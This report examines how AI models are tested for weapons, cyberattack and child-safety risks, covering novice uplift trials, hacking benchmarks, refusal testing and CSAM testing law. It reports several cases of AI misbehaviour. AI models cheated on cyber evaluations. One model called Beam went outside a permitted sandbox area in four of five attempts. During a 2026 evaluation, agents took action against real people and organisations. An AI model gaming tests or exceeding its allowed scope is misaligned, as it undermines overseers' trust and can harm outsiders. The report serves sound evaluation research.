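Some of Beam's low score may also come from refusals. On BioTIER, Beam refused high-risk biology prompts far more often than Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the version in the trial only as a pre-launch checkpoint and does not mention removing its refusals first. If participants made no progress because Beam kept refusing to help, the trial measured a safeguard that an attacker with the weights could remove. Reflection could clarify this by reporting how often Beam refused during the five hours.

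Ten novices using Beam did no better than ten using Kimi K3, a model anyone could already download. This is weak evidence that Beam isn't far more helpful than Kimi K3.

### Larger trials

Several other teams have run trials with a control group, and their results are harder to summarise than Reflection's. The biggest, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 without developers' usual filters. Participants had eight weeks and a fully equipped laboratory to complete five tasks that together modelled work with a virus. They got safety training and some practice with the models but no scientific instructions.

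By then, OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own fields (METR, 2026). Yet only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models often gave wrong details on the more technical tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

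So few people finished that the trial couldn't have detected even a doubling of the success rate. The people with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. This much uncertainty remained after eight weeks with 153 people, so a five-hour test with 20 people can't settle the question.

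The effect was much larger on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues, who worked mainly at Scale AI and SecureBio, gave 57 novices biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate (range 2.63 to 6.87) as those who had only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models, although these were commercial products with safeguards.

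The models often did better on their own than the novices did with their help. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to people not knowing how to get the best out of the models. If so, a benchmark score overstates what a beginner can get from a model in conversation. The same limit won't apply to an agent that does the computer work itself, as in ABC-Bench, but a person still has to carry out the hands-on work.

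*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from these two trials that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical experiments. Beam's result therefore looks odd, because Reflection's participants had to write a plan, not do laboratory work. Planning is closer to the kind of work where AI has helped novices a great deal, yet they still scored almost nothing. The short time limit, the ban on other sources, the strict criteria and Beam's refusals could each explain the low scores at least as well as a lack of ability in the model.

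Amazon and Nemesys Insights, the company that also prepared the scoring for Beam's trial, have published a design that avoids some of these problems. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to write plans for hypothetical attacks of all four CBRN types. One group had only ordinary internet tools, and another had a model from the start. A third group planned without the model and then revised its plans with the model's help. The researchers could therefore measure separately how much the model helped people create a plan and how much it helped them improve one. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

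The specialists sometimes rated the model-assisted plans as equal to expert instruction, but Gupta and colleagues could confirm a material uplift only for radiological weapons. So a model can give excellent answers and still add little, presumably because people can find much of the same material elsewhere or don't use the answers well. Reflection's benchmarks can't measure uplift because they have no human control group. The finding applies to one model before its release, and other models, including Beam, may differ.

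Who takes part in a trial matters about as much as how it is run. Gupta and colleagues generally required at least one college course in a relevant subject but excluded anyone with a degree in it. Reflection chose people with no scientific background, who are the least likely to succeed with any tool. The review of AI and biosecurity suggests that people with basic university training may benefit more, since they can ask better questions and judge the answers. In his master's thesis, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), James Zhang argues that developers should state exactly what kind of attacker they have in mind before they start testing. He considers this especially urgent for open-weight models, which developers can't recall. Reflection specified novices but has no comparable trial with more capable participants.

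Developers have a practical excuse for running small trials. In GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, a researcher who worked on the laboratory trial writes that rigorous long-term studies don't fit commercial release schedules. He wants separate trials every six months, so developers could check whether their quicker tests are predictive, and he thinks finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. The laboratory trial's results came out in February 2026 and concern models that are now well over a year old. Reflection says it is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

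### Uneven coverage of the five kinds of weapon

Nearly everything above concerns biology. The table shows what Reflection reports for each kind of weapon. The refusal rates come from Reflection's in-house conversations, where Beam refused more often than it did on BioTIER.

| Weapon | Tests of Beam's ability | Tests of refusal and resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Four knowledge tests, two design tasks, trial with 20 novices | BioTIER; in-house test (83.3% refused or redirected); Gray Swan's automated attacks; hired red team |
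| Chemical | One multiple-choice test | In-house test (86.2%); Gray Swan's automated attacks; hired red team |
| Radiological and nuclear | None reported | In-house test (87.8%); hired red team |
| Explosive | None reported | Some of Gray Swan's chemistry tasks |

The only direct evidence about chemical weapons ability comes from the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public benchmark. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%. Beam scored 62.4%, near the bottom of a range from 58.6% to 78.2%. Reflection describes Beam's abilities in this area as limited.

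That description is open to doubt, because Beam may well know more chemistry than its 62.4% score indicates. Reflection gave each model the question, calculated how likely it was to continue with A, B, C or D, and took the most likely letter as its answer. This stops refusals from lowering the score, but it also stops a model from reasoning, which is one of the things Reflection built Beam to do. Meta reports considerably higher scores on the same questions. Kimi K2.5 got 82% in Meta's comparison, while the newer Kimi K3 got 77% in Reflection's. Kimi K3 is unlikely to know less chemistry than its predecessor, so Reflection's method probably lowers the scores. Meta also measured 77.1% for Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from April 2025, and considers the test largely saturated among leading models.

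Reflection concludes that Beam's chemical knowledge "remains at the level of general, publicly available science". But the benchmark excludes anything its creators thought too sensitive to publish, so even a perfectly accurate score couldn't show whether Beam's knowledge goes further.

The rating for chemical weapons also draws on outside testing by Gray Swan. Because its scoring required fairly complete answers, the results partly reflect Beam's ability to help as well as its willingness. Gray Swan's chemistry set covers more than chemical weapons. Of the 150 tasks in Reflection's topic counts, 85 concern chemical weapons, 35 explosives and 30 illegal drugs. If Gray Swan drew its stated 50 scenarios in the same proportions, only about 28 concerned chemical weapons. Reflection gives one result for the whole set, so it's unclear whether Beam resisted equally well on all three topics.

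Requests about radiological and nuclear weapons have the highest refusal rate in the table, but there is no test of the model's ability to help with them, and Reflection doesn't explain why. One likely reason is that governments keep much of the nuclear knowledge secret, which makes a good test hard to write and perhaps dangerous to own. Another is that weapons-grade material is extremely hard to get, even with an AI model's help.

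Both reasons are much stronger for nuclear weapons than for radiological ones, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Such material has ordinary medical and industrial uses, but Reflection treats the two types of weapon as a single category. Radiological weapons are also the only type for which Gupta and colleagues confirmed that a model gave non-experts meaningful help. Their study came out in July 2026, three months before Beam's release, and Nemesys Insights worked on both projects.

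Other developers' reports also have gaps. Gupta and colleagues cite a review that found no model report met a standard set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. Developers test these two areas most.

Explosives get the least attention, although attackers use them far more often than the other four. Some of the in-house prompts about violence may deal with bombs, but Reflection doesn't report them separately. People have long made explosives without AI, so a model might add little, but Reflection hasn't published a test that would show this.

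## How are cyberattack abilities tested?

Cyber tests are much more realistic than biology tests, because testers can let a model break into a computer they own but can't let it build a biological weapon. The model gets software tools and a target, and works alone until it succeeds or reaches a set limit. The target may be a puzzle with a hidden answer, a real program with a known flaw, or an imitation of a company's network.

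### Hacking puzzles

A capture-the-flag challenge is a computer system with a deliberate weakness and a hidden piece of text, the flag. It runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should keep the model away from other people's machines. A model that submits the right text has presumably broken in, so nobody has to judge the quality of its work.

Reflection ran 50 of these challenges, all written by Irregular. Forty test a single skill. The other ten come from a set called CyScenarioBench and require a chain of steps, from exploring a system to acting as an intruder inside it. The model can study the target's code in some challenges but has to probe the target in others. The model can issue up to 1,000 commands and gets no credit for partial solutions.

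Irregular rated 14 of the 50 challenges easy, 21 medium, 14 hard and one expert. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam solved nine of the easy ones and about half of the medium ones, but not the expert one. It solved the second-highest number of hard ones, though no model solved more than six of them. The two best models solved 31 challenges, and the weakest solved six. Beam did better than the other Western open models but worse than the overall leaders.

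Reflection concludes that Beam "reliably handles routine, well-scoped exploitation". This is generous, because Beam solved only nine of the 14 easy challenges, while most of the other models solved all or nearly all of them. Oddly, Beam still came second on the hard challenges. This may be chance, since there were so few challenges. Beam may also have refused some of them, in which case its score understates its ability. Reflection doesn't report how many Beam refused.

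The expert result tells us even less, because there was only one expert challenge and only one model solved it.

Irregular tested Beam on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, attacking networks and evading detection. Beam's average success rate on individual tasks was 43% to 60%, depending on the category, but it didn't complete any of the long scenarios. Irregular thought Beam could give skilled operators limited help with narrow tasks, but couldn't plan and carry out a realistic operation by itself.

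GLM-5.2's results were similar in Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026). It did best on single-skill tasks and solved none of the CyScenarioBench challenges. It also failed every task in a third set, FrontierCyber, which tests open-ended research on real targets. But it often explored the target successfully or completed an early stage of the break-in before getting stuck. In some failed challenges, it had already run its own code on the target or reached the internal network.

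A score of zero doesn't reflect any of this progress. That is reasonable if the question is whether a model can attack without supervision. But an expert could take over where the model gets stuck, and might find even a model that scored zero very useful.

### Exploits for real software

Flaws in real software are accidental and can be much harder to use than those planted in a puzzle. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each one, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, so it doesn't have to discover the flaw itself. Its task is to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, and make it as powerful as it can.

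The scoring gives partial credit. Its 16 milestones range from modest ones, such as crashing the software, to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. A model's score is the share of milestones it reaches across the 41 flaws, so it can score 30% without a single complete takeover.

The US government's centre for testing AI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), used this benchmark in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

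On ExploitBench, which uses real software, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. It came closer to Opus 4.8 on CAISI's collection of difficult capture-the-flag puzzles, scoring 39.3% against 48.4%. That is about four-fifths of Opus 4.8's score, compared with little more than half on ExploitBench. A developer who tested GLM-5.2 only with puzzles would have overestimated how close it was to the closed models.

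CAISI also noted that Z.ai had published no cyber results for GLM-5.2. Z.ai did publish some for the next model, GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities. It scored higher than two leading American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but both did better than GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. Z.ai initially gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3.

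Independent testers have since tried GLM-5.3 on something close to a real attack. Software makers sometimes publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study that code to find the flaw that users still have. An October 2026 report in *Open-weight models*, a collection of work by the research group Epoch AI, describes how GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Giving the model a patch, as ExploitBench does, is therefore less artificial than it looks.

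### Simulated networks

Breaking into one program is usually only part of an attack. A criminal who wants a company's data may have to move through many machines, collecting passwords and access rights. Testers imitate this with a cyber range, a simulated network with a planned route from an entry point to a final goal. They count how many steps the model completes and how often it reaches the goal.

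The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a range called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, four sections and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to finish it. In each attempt, a model can read and write at most 100 million tokens in total (a token is a word or part of one).

AISI and CAISI used both this range and ExploitBench to test Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI launched on 16 July 2026 and planned to release as open weights by 27 July. The agencies published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later released the weights.

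The table gives the main results. The average ExploitBench score for the strongest US models comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, and the other results come from the agencies.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Flaws exploited to run arbitrary code | Average step reached on the range | Complete runs of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | Not given | 11 of 32 | None |
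| Kimi K3 | 32% | 0 of 41 | 17 of 32 | 1 in 10 |
| Strongest US closed models | 76.2% on average | 20 of 41 on average | 28.5 of 32 | 6 in 10 and 7 in 10 for the best two |

The agencies correctly concluded that Kimi K3 was "significantly below" the most recent leading models, but those models were exceptionally strong. Kimi K3 scored only about six points below the score CAISI had recorded for Opus 4.8 earlier that month. This comparison is rough because GLM-5.2's score differs by nearly three points between the two assessments, and the later one doesn't explain why.

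The most worrying result for Kimi K3 is its one complete run in ten attempts. The agencies took it to mean that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once someone had given it access. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and the true rate could be anything from below 1% to about 45%.

Even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If the true rate were 10%, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about two-thirds of the time. Attempts are also cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a full run costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. A real company might notice the first failed attempt and shut the attacker out, so the calculation applies best to an attacker with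 many poorly protected targets.

AISI has since built harder ranges. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that Moonshot's newer open-weight model matched Anthropic's closed model on three new ranges with stronger security. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro completed one of them in three out of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Ten attempts are too few for that difference to be meaningful. Neither model finished the hardest range.

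These results are striking because Moonshot had tried to make the model worse at hacking. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot announced the reduction when it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Perhaps the reduction was small, or perhaps the model would otherwise have outperformed Mythos 5. We can't tell which from AISI's comparison; that would take a test of the model before and after the change.

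### Tools and computing budget

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software, which testers call a harness, to run its commands and return the results. A good harness can help a model keep track of a long job or recover from a mistake, and a poor one can make a capable model look incompetent.

Reflection tested Beam with its own harness, Mirror, which it hadn't tuned for security work. Reflection acknowledges that a better harness could raise Beam's score significantly, but says this wouldn't overturn its conclusion about the model. That may be true, but Reflection reports results with only one harness. A serious attacker would try several, including any built after Beam's release.

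eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test by the security company Graphistry, in which GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges and a Claude Opus model in Graphistry's own harness solved 35. eWeek takes this as a sign that tooling can change the outcome, but the model and the harness may both have differed, so the scores don't show how much of the gap is due to either. Running one model in two harnesses would be a better way to measure the harness's effect.

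The computing budget also matters, because hacking involves many dead ends and a model that has used up its tokens can't try another approach. AISI has found that raising the token limit changes both a model's measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A published score therefore applies only to the budget used in the test, and a well-funded attacker can exceed that budget.

Giving models more tokens doesn't necessarily change how they compare. AISI normally gives models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When it repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens per task and a larger set of 96 tasks, the open models matched the same closed models as before. AISI still thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

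### What a sandbox leaves out

The Last Ones has no security team looking for intruders and no software to stop them, so a model faces no consequences for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. The range's builders also included a route to the goal, which a real network may not have. These differences make the test easier than a real attack on a well-run company.

Testers probably leave out live defenders for practical reasons. People would respond differently on each run, so one model might outscore another just because its opponent was tired. The defenders would also have to sit through dozens of long attempts. Testing against a real company's staff and systems would require its permission and could do damage.

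Automatic defenses avoid most of these problems because they behave the same way each time. AIAIAI.FYI lists real-time antivirus software, signed network traffic and patched machines among the features of AISI's new ranges, and reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro got around them in some runs. This weakens the argument that models succeed only because the ranges have no defenses. A security team that notices something strange and disconnects the network is still harder to get past.

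Keeping a capable model inside the test is also difficult. AISI reports that AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation in 2026. AISI has since tightened the security of its testing environment.

Another problem is cheating, which AISI has found in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model may get a flag by a method that the testers didn't intend and that wouldn't work on a real target. A correct flag therefore doesn't prove that the model solved the challenge as intended, although Reflection calls the scoring of Irregular's challenges "fully objective". Gray Swan gave Beam a capture-the-flag exercise that it could complete only by going outside the permitted area, and Beam did so in four out of five attempts. It never went outside the area when it could solve the exercise within the rules.

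A score may be too high because the test lacks defenses or the model cheats, or too low because of a weak harness, a small budget or refusals. These errors won't reliably cancel out. Evaluators can reduce them by reading the model's attempts as well as counting successes.

### Refusals

Recent open-weight models have rarely refused the tasks in these tests. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks. Kimi K3.1 Pro accepted every task, and AISI didn't need a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals). DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused AISI's short tasks, so the testers asked again until it complied.

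CAISI tested GLM-5.2's refusals in two ways. It first sent 30 requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorized purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. CAISI then gave it ten ExploitBench tasks and counted the messages exchanged before it refused to continue, up to a limit of 300, but it never refused.

This helps explain SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive-cyber tasks, which seems at first to contradict CAISI's finding on malicious requests. The model's response depends on what the user says about the purpose, and it does the task if the user says nothing incriminating, as in typical exploit development. By contrast, The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark with it.

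A security researcher who wants to prove that a flaw is serious may need the same exploit as a criminal, so Opus's behavior is not obviously better for everyone. Because Z.ai can't check who is using a downloaded model, it would have had to choose between refusing both and helping both.

Tests that use only openly malicious requests overstate how often a model refuses to help with attacks. Gray Swan's cyber scenarios for Beam were better balanced, with 54 malicious requests and 46 dual-use ones.

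CAISI didn't test any model after removing its trained refusals. This probably made little difference to GLM-5.2's exploit scores, since the model wasn't refusing those tasks. It could matter more for Beam. OpenAI reported such a test for gpt-oss, but Reflection reported none for Beam.

### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI measures the gap between open and closed models in months. It takes an open model, finds a closed model with similar results and compares their release dates. In July 2026 it estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber abilities, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

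The range reflects two kinds of test. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. This held at every difficulty level, from tasks a technically minded beginner could do to ones that usually need more than ten years' experience. On simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI puts less weight on the second comparison because it had only a few simulated networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

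Other estimates are close to AISI's. CAISI also matched GLM-5.2's cyber abilities to Opus 4.6, and Epoch AI calculated a gap of six to seven months in October. Irregular agreed that GLM-5.2 was in a similar range to Opus 4.6 overall, but found it less reliable and clearly weaker on long scenarios.

AISI warned in July that its estimate didn't predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since provided much of the answer. It was released in October, four months after Mythos 5, and its weights followed in November. AISI thinks the gap between open and closed models has broadly held, while the abilities anyone can download have increased considerably.

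AISI sees the gap as time for defenders to use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. A steady gap of four to seven months is short for an organisation that takes a year to replace an old system.

The estimate also compares open models with closed ones that most attackers can't fully use. The agencies tested the US models' capabilities with some safeguards switched off, but customers get those models behind filters that may block an attack. An open model that is months behind in ability can therefore be more useful to a criminal than a closed one.

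### People working with a model

In all the tests above, the model works alone. In 2024, Meta instead measured whether Llama 3 405B made people better hackers. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half with other technical backgrounds. Each person spent an hour on a hacking challenge with search engines but no AI, then an hour on a different challenge with the model's help.

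The novices completed 22% more stages with the model and spent about nine minutes less on each. The experts completed 6% fewer stages. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished either challenge.

Everyone used the model in the second hour, after an hour of practice, which would tend to make it look more helpful than it was. On the other hand, some people were short of time in the second hour because it ran into their meetings. Giving half the participants the model first would have reduced the effect of practice.

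The result was good evidence about Llama 3 405B, which also failed every time it tried to exploit a target by itself in 85 automated runs. But it provides very little evidence about current models. In 2024, Wan and colleagues wrote that no AI system had been shown to beat conventional tools and manual methods at finding and exploiting flaws in large real-world programs. Two years later, Kimi K3 completed a 20-hour network attack without human help.

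The trial has one advantage over the newer tests: it compared people's results with and without AI. If a model can attack alone, this comparison matters less for unskilled users, who can leave the work to it. It still matters for experts, who may gain a lot from a model that fails on its own. NIST has published draft guidance on measuring uplift, with comments open until 22 February 2027.

### The case for defenders

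Open weights offer defenders some practical advantages beyond the skills that attack and defense share. AISI points out that an organisation can adapt such a model to its own systems, run it without sending sensitive data to another company, and rely on it staying the same. Defenders may also value a model that doesn't refuse requests a cautious closed model has turned down.

Evidence suggests the models are good enough for this work. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that GLM-5.2 matched leading US models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities. The hosting site Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can later stop millions.

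Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week, which a hospital can't do. Epoch AI's Firefox result supports him on this point, because the exploits worked after a fix was published but before it reached users' computers. A model that is better at finding flaws doesn't shorten that gap unless software makers also ship updates faster.

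Delangue's argument is strongest for organisations that have skilled staff and can act quickly on what a model finds, such as Hugging Face, while Papadatos's is strongest for organisations that have neither advantage. An open release reaches attackers and both kinds of defender at once, so its overall effect depends on how many vulnerable organisations can respond quickly enough. Reflection counted the benefit to defenders as a reason for Beam's "Limited" cyber rating, but the tests it reports to support that rating measure only attack abilities.

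## How is child safety tested when the law forbids creating the material?

Testers cannot directly check whether an image model will produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because the image that proves it is itself illegal. They can test other risks more directly, by attacking a computer they own or asking for a laboratory plan that nobody carries out. For child safety, developers rely mostly on text conversations and on indirect methods that never produce an image. Yet much of the recorded harm involves images and videos from altered open-weight models.

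### The law in the United States

US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly produce or possess CSAM, including realistic computer-generated images, and has no exception for people testing AI models. A person charged with possession has a narrow defense if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without showing them to anyone else. This might protect someone who came across an image by accident, but a red team makes many attempts on purpose and keeps the results for colleagues to study, so it could hardly rely on this defense.

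Riana Pfefferkorn's *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (2024) explains that the First Amendment's free speech protection covers some AI-generated material but not, for example, faked sexual images of real teenage girls. This doesn't help testers much, because nobody can fully predict what an image model will produce, and a tester learns whether an image is legal only after making it.

Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, wants Congress to create a safe harbor, or legal protection for responsible testers. The proposal, described in Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, would let companies test their models rigorously without fear of prosecution. She repeated the call in the New York Times in January 2026, after Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had created sexualized images of people without their consent.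 In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, she writes that current laws neither adequately protect well-meaning testers nor properly distinguish them from malicious users, and that this scares companies away from testing.

She cites computer security as a precedent. As Newser summarizes the argument, the Justice Department protected "good-faith" security researchers only in 2022, after major hacks by Russian adversaries, and Congress shouldn't wait for a similar disaster with AI. The comparison is fair, but a safe harbor for CSAM testing would be harder to write. Finding a software flaw doesn't necessarily hurt anyone, while a tester who generates an abuse image of a real child has arguably harmed that child, even if nobody else sees it. The law would have to specify who may test, how they store the results and when they delete them,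 and stop offenders from claiming to be researchers.

Stanford HAI's page of media appearances by Riana Pfefferkorn says the outcry over the Grok scandal forced Musk to restrict the chatbot. The developer of an open-weight image model couldn't restrict copies people had already downloaded, so it has more need to test before release, but the same legal reasons not to.

### The British testing defence

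The UK has passed a law to deal with this problem, but the law doesn't by itself allow any developer to start testing. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025), Home Office minister David Hanson wrote that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they tested whether a model could produce CSAM. The government's Crime and Policing Bill already contained a power to authorise tests of abuse-image generators. On 12 November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to extend that power to other kinds of help with child sexual abuse, such as advice on grooming, and to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

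Under the scheme described in the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), ministers would first need both houses of Parliament to approve regulations giving authorised testers a defence to specified offences. Ministers could then authorise particular testers without going back to Parliament. They could attach conditions, charge fees to cover their costs and withdraw an authorisation. A tester who broke the conditions could face a fine.

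The UK government had only proposed a power to approve testing when Greenberg, in *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, reported that it had approved testing by charities and technology companies. The bill became law on 29 April 2026. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet from that May, describes the testing defence as a power for ministers to use and names no authorised tester. Until the regulations are in place, a British developer is no better protected than before. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing from July, notes that only certain parts of the Act took effect on 29 June.

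Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also creates an offence that could make testing riskier. Anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies a generator of child sexual abuse images faces up to five years in prison. The official legislation website lists the section as not yet in force. However, InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026) cites an October Guardian report in which a government spokesperson described such models as already banned.

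This offence directly affects how open-weight models can be tested. To assess weapons and hacking risks, testers can train a model to stop refusing and then measure what it can do. If they deliberately trained an image model to produce CSAM, they could commit the offence before generating any images. Section 72 has defences for the intelligence agencies, for the regulator Ofcom and for people acting to prevent or investigate crime, but none specifically for developers. A developer could argue that its test was meant to prevent crime, but it would have to prove this in court. The testing defence is meant to remove that uncertainty, and the factsheet includes testing what such generators can do as an example of a permitted purpose.

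Testing with text also carries legal risk in Britain. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland it has been a crime since 2015 to possess written advice on sexually abusing children. If a chatbot gives such advice during a test, the log of the conversation could count as illegal material. The tester could claim a legitimate reason for having it, but again would have to prove it. This is presumably why Hanson's letter mentions grooming advice as well as images.

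### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act has banned AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of people, since 2 December 2026. The amendment that introduced the ban also covers AI-generated CSAM. The ban gives developers of image tools another reason to find out what their products can do. The Act mostly doesn't apply to research and testing before release, so the ban itself shouldn't prevent a test, but it doesn't protect testers from national laws against creating or possessing CSAM.

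Those laws were still developing in 2026. In March, while lawmakers were negotiating new EU rules, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and works to have them removed, urged the EU to criminalise AI-generated abuse material in all forms (*Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse*, 2026). A company that tests in several countries may therefore have to satisfy several definitions of the crime, and will probably design its tests for the strictest.

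### What testers do instead

Reflection limited its tests of Beam to text it considered legal for red-teaming. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists topics such as grooming, sextortion (threatening to share someone's sexual images), trafficking and attempts to present abuse as normal. People wrote some of the prompts and a program generated the others, in both single messages and longer conversations.

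Reflection also tested innocent conversations on the same subjects. A victim may want to tell someone about abuse, a parent may want to know the signs of grooming, and a teacher may need information for a lesson. A model that refuses whenever the subject comes up won't help any of them.

These conversations are hard to score. In Reflection's general test suite, a model passes a harmless request if it answers or asks for clarification, and fails if it refuses or redirects the user. This rule works for a teacher's question, but if a child describes being abused, the best reply may be to direct them to a helpline, which could count as a failure. Reflection doesn't explain how it scored disclosures in its separate tests on sexual abuse. A specialist in child protection would probably have to read the replies to judge them.

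Legal caution may also have kept the prompts relatively mild. Reflection says it will refine them "to cover a wider range of severity within legally permissible limits", which suggests the current set covers a narrower range than the law allows. A model that does well on these prompts could still do badly on more severe ones.

For image models, testers can use proxies, which are lawful tests whose results indicate something about the unlawful case. One proxy is to switch off the image generator and record whether the filter blocks a request, without producing an image. This is a good test of a hosted service, but not of an open-weight model, because its users can remove the filter.

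Another proxy is whether the model can produce lawful sexual content involving adults. If it can't, the released version is less likely to produce abuse images. If it can, the developer has reason to worry but still doesn't know how the model would respond to an illegal request. Neither proxy shows what the model would do after someone trained it on new material.

The best-known industry standard, *Safety by Design for Generative AI*, works within these limits. Two non-profits published it in April 2024: Thorn, which builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human. Companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI committed to its principles. They agreed to stress-test their models to see whether they can produce abuse material, but only within the law. They also agreed to clean their training data, to release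 models only after evaluating them for child safety, and to keep their services from spreading tools made for abuse.

That last commitment matters for open weights because people who alter a model need somewhere to distribute it. Civitai, a site where people share image models, also signed. But the commitments are voluntary and set no minimum score for a model, so two companies could both claim to have kept them after very different amounts of testing.

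Testers also have a practical reason to avoid generating the material, even where they might have permission. The strain that viewing abuse images puts on content moderators and police is well documented, and red-teamers would face it too. Automated judges could reduce that strain, but someone would still have to check the judges' output.

### Cleaning the training data

Before there is a model to test, a developer can reduce the risk by removing abuse images from the training data. Stanford Law School's *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM* discusses the work of David Thiel, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, whose 2023 study confirmed more than a thousand links to abuse images in the training dataset LAION-5B. The dataset was a public list of links to more than five billion images, and developers had used parts of it to train popular open image models.

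Developers can search for such images without anyone looking at them. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes, short codes computed from images they have already identified. A program computes the hash of each image in the dataset and flags any that match. This works well for known images, including many slightly edited copies, but it can't recognise an image that nobody has reported. Other programs try to detect new material, but they more often miss abusive images and flag harmless ones.

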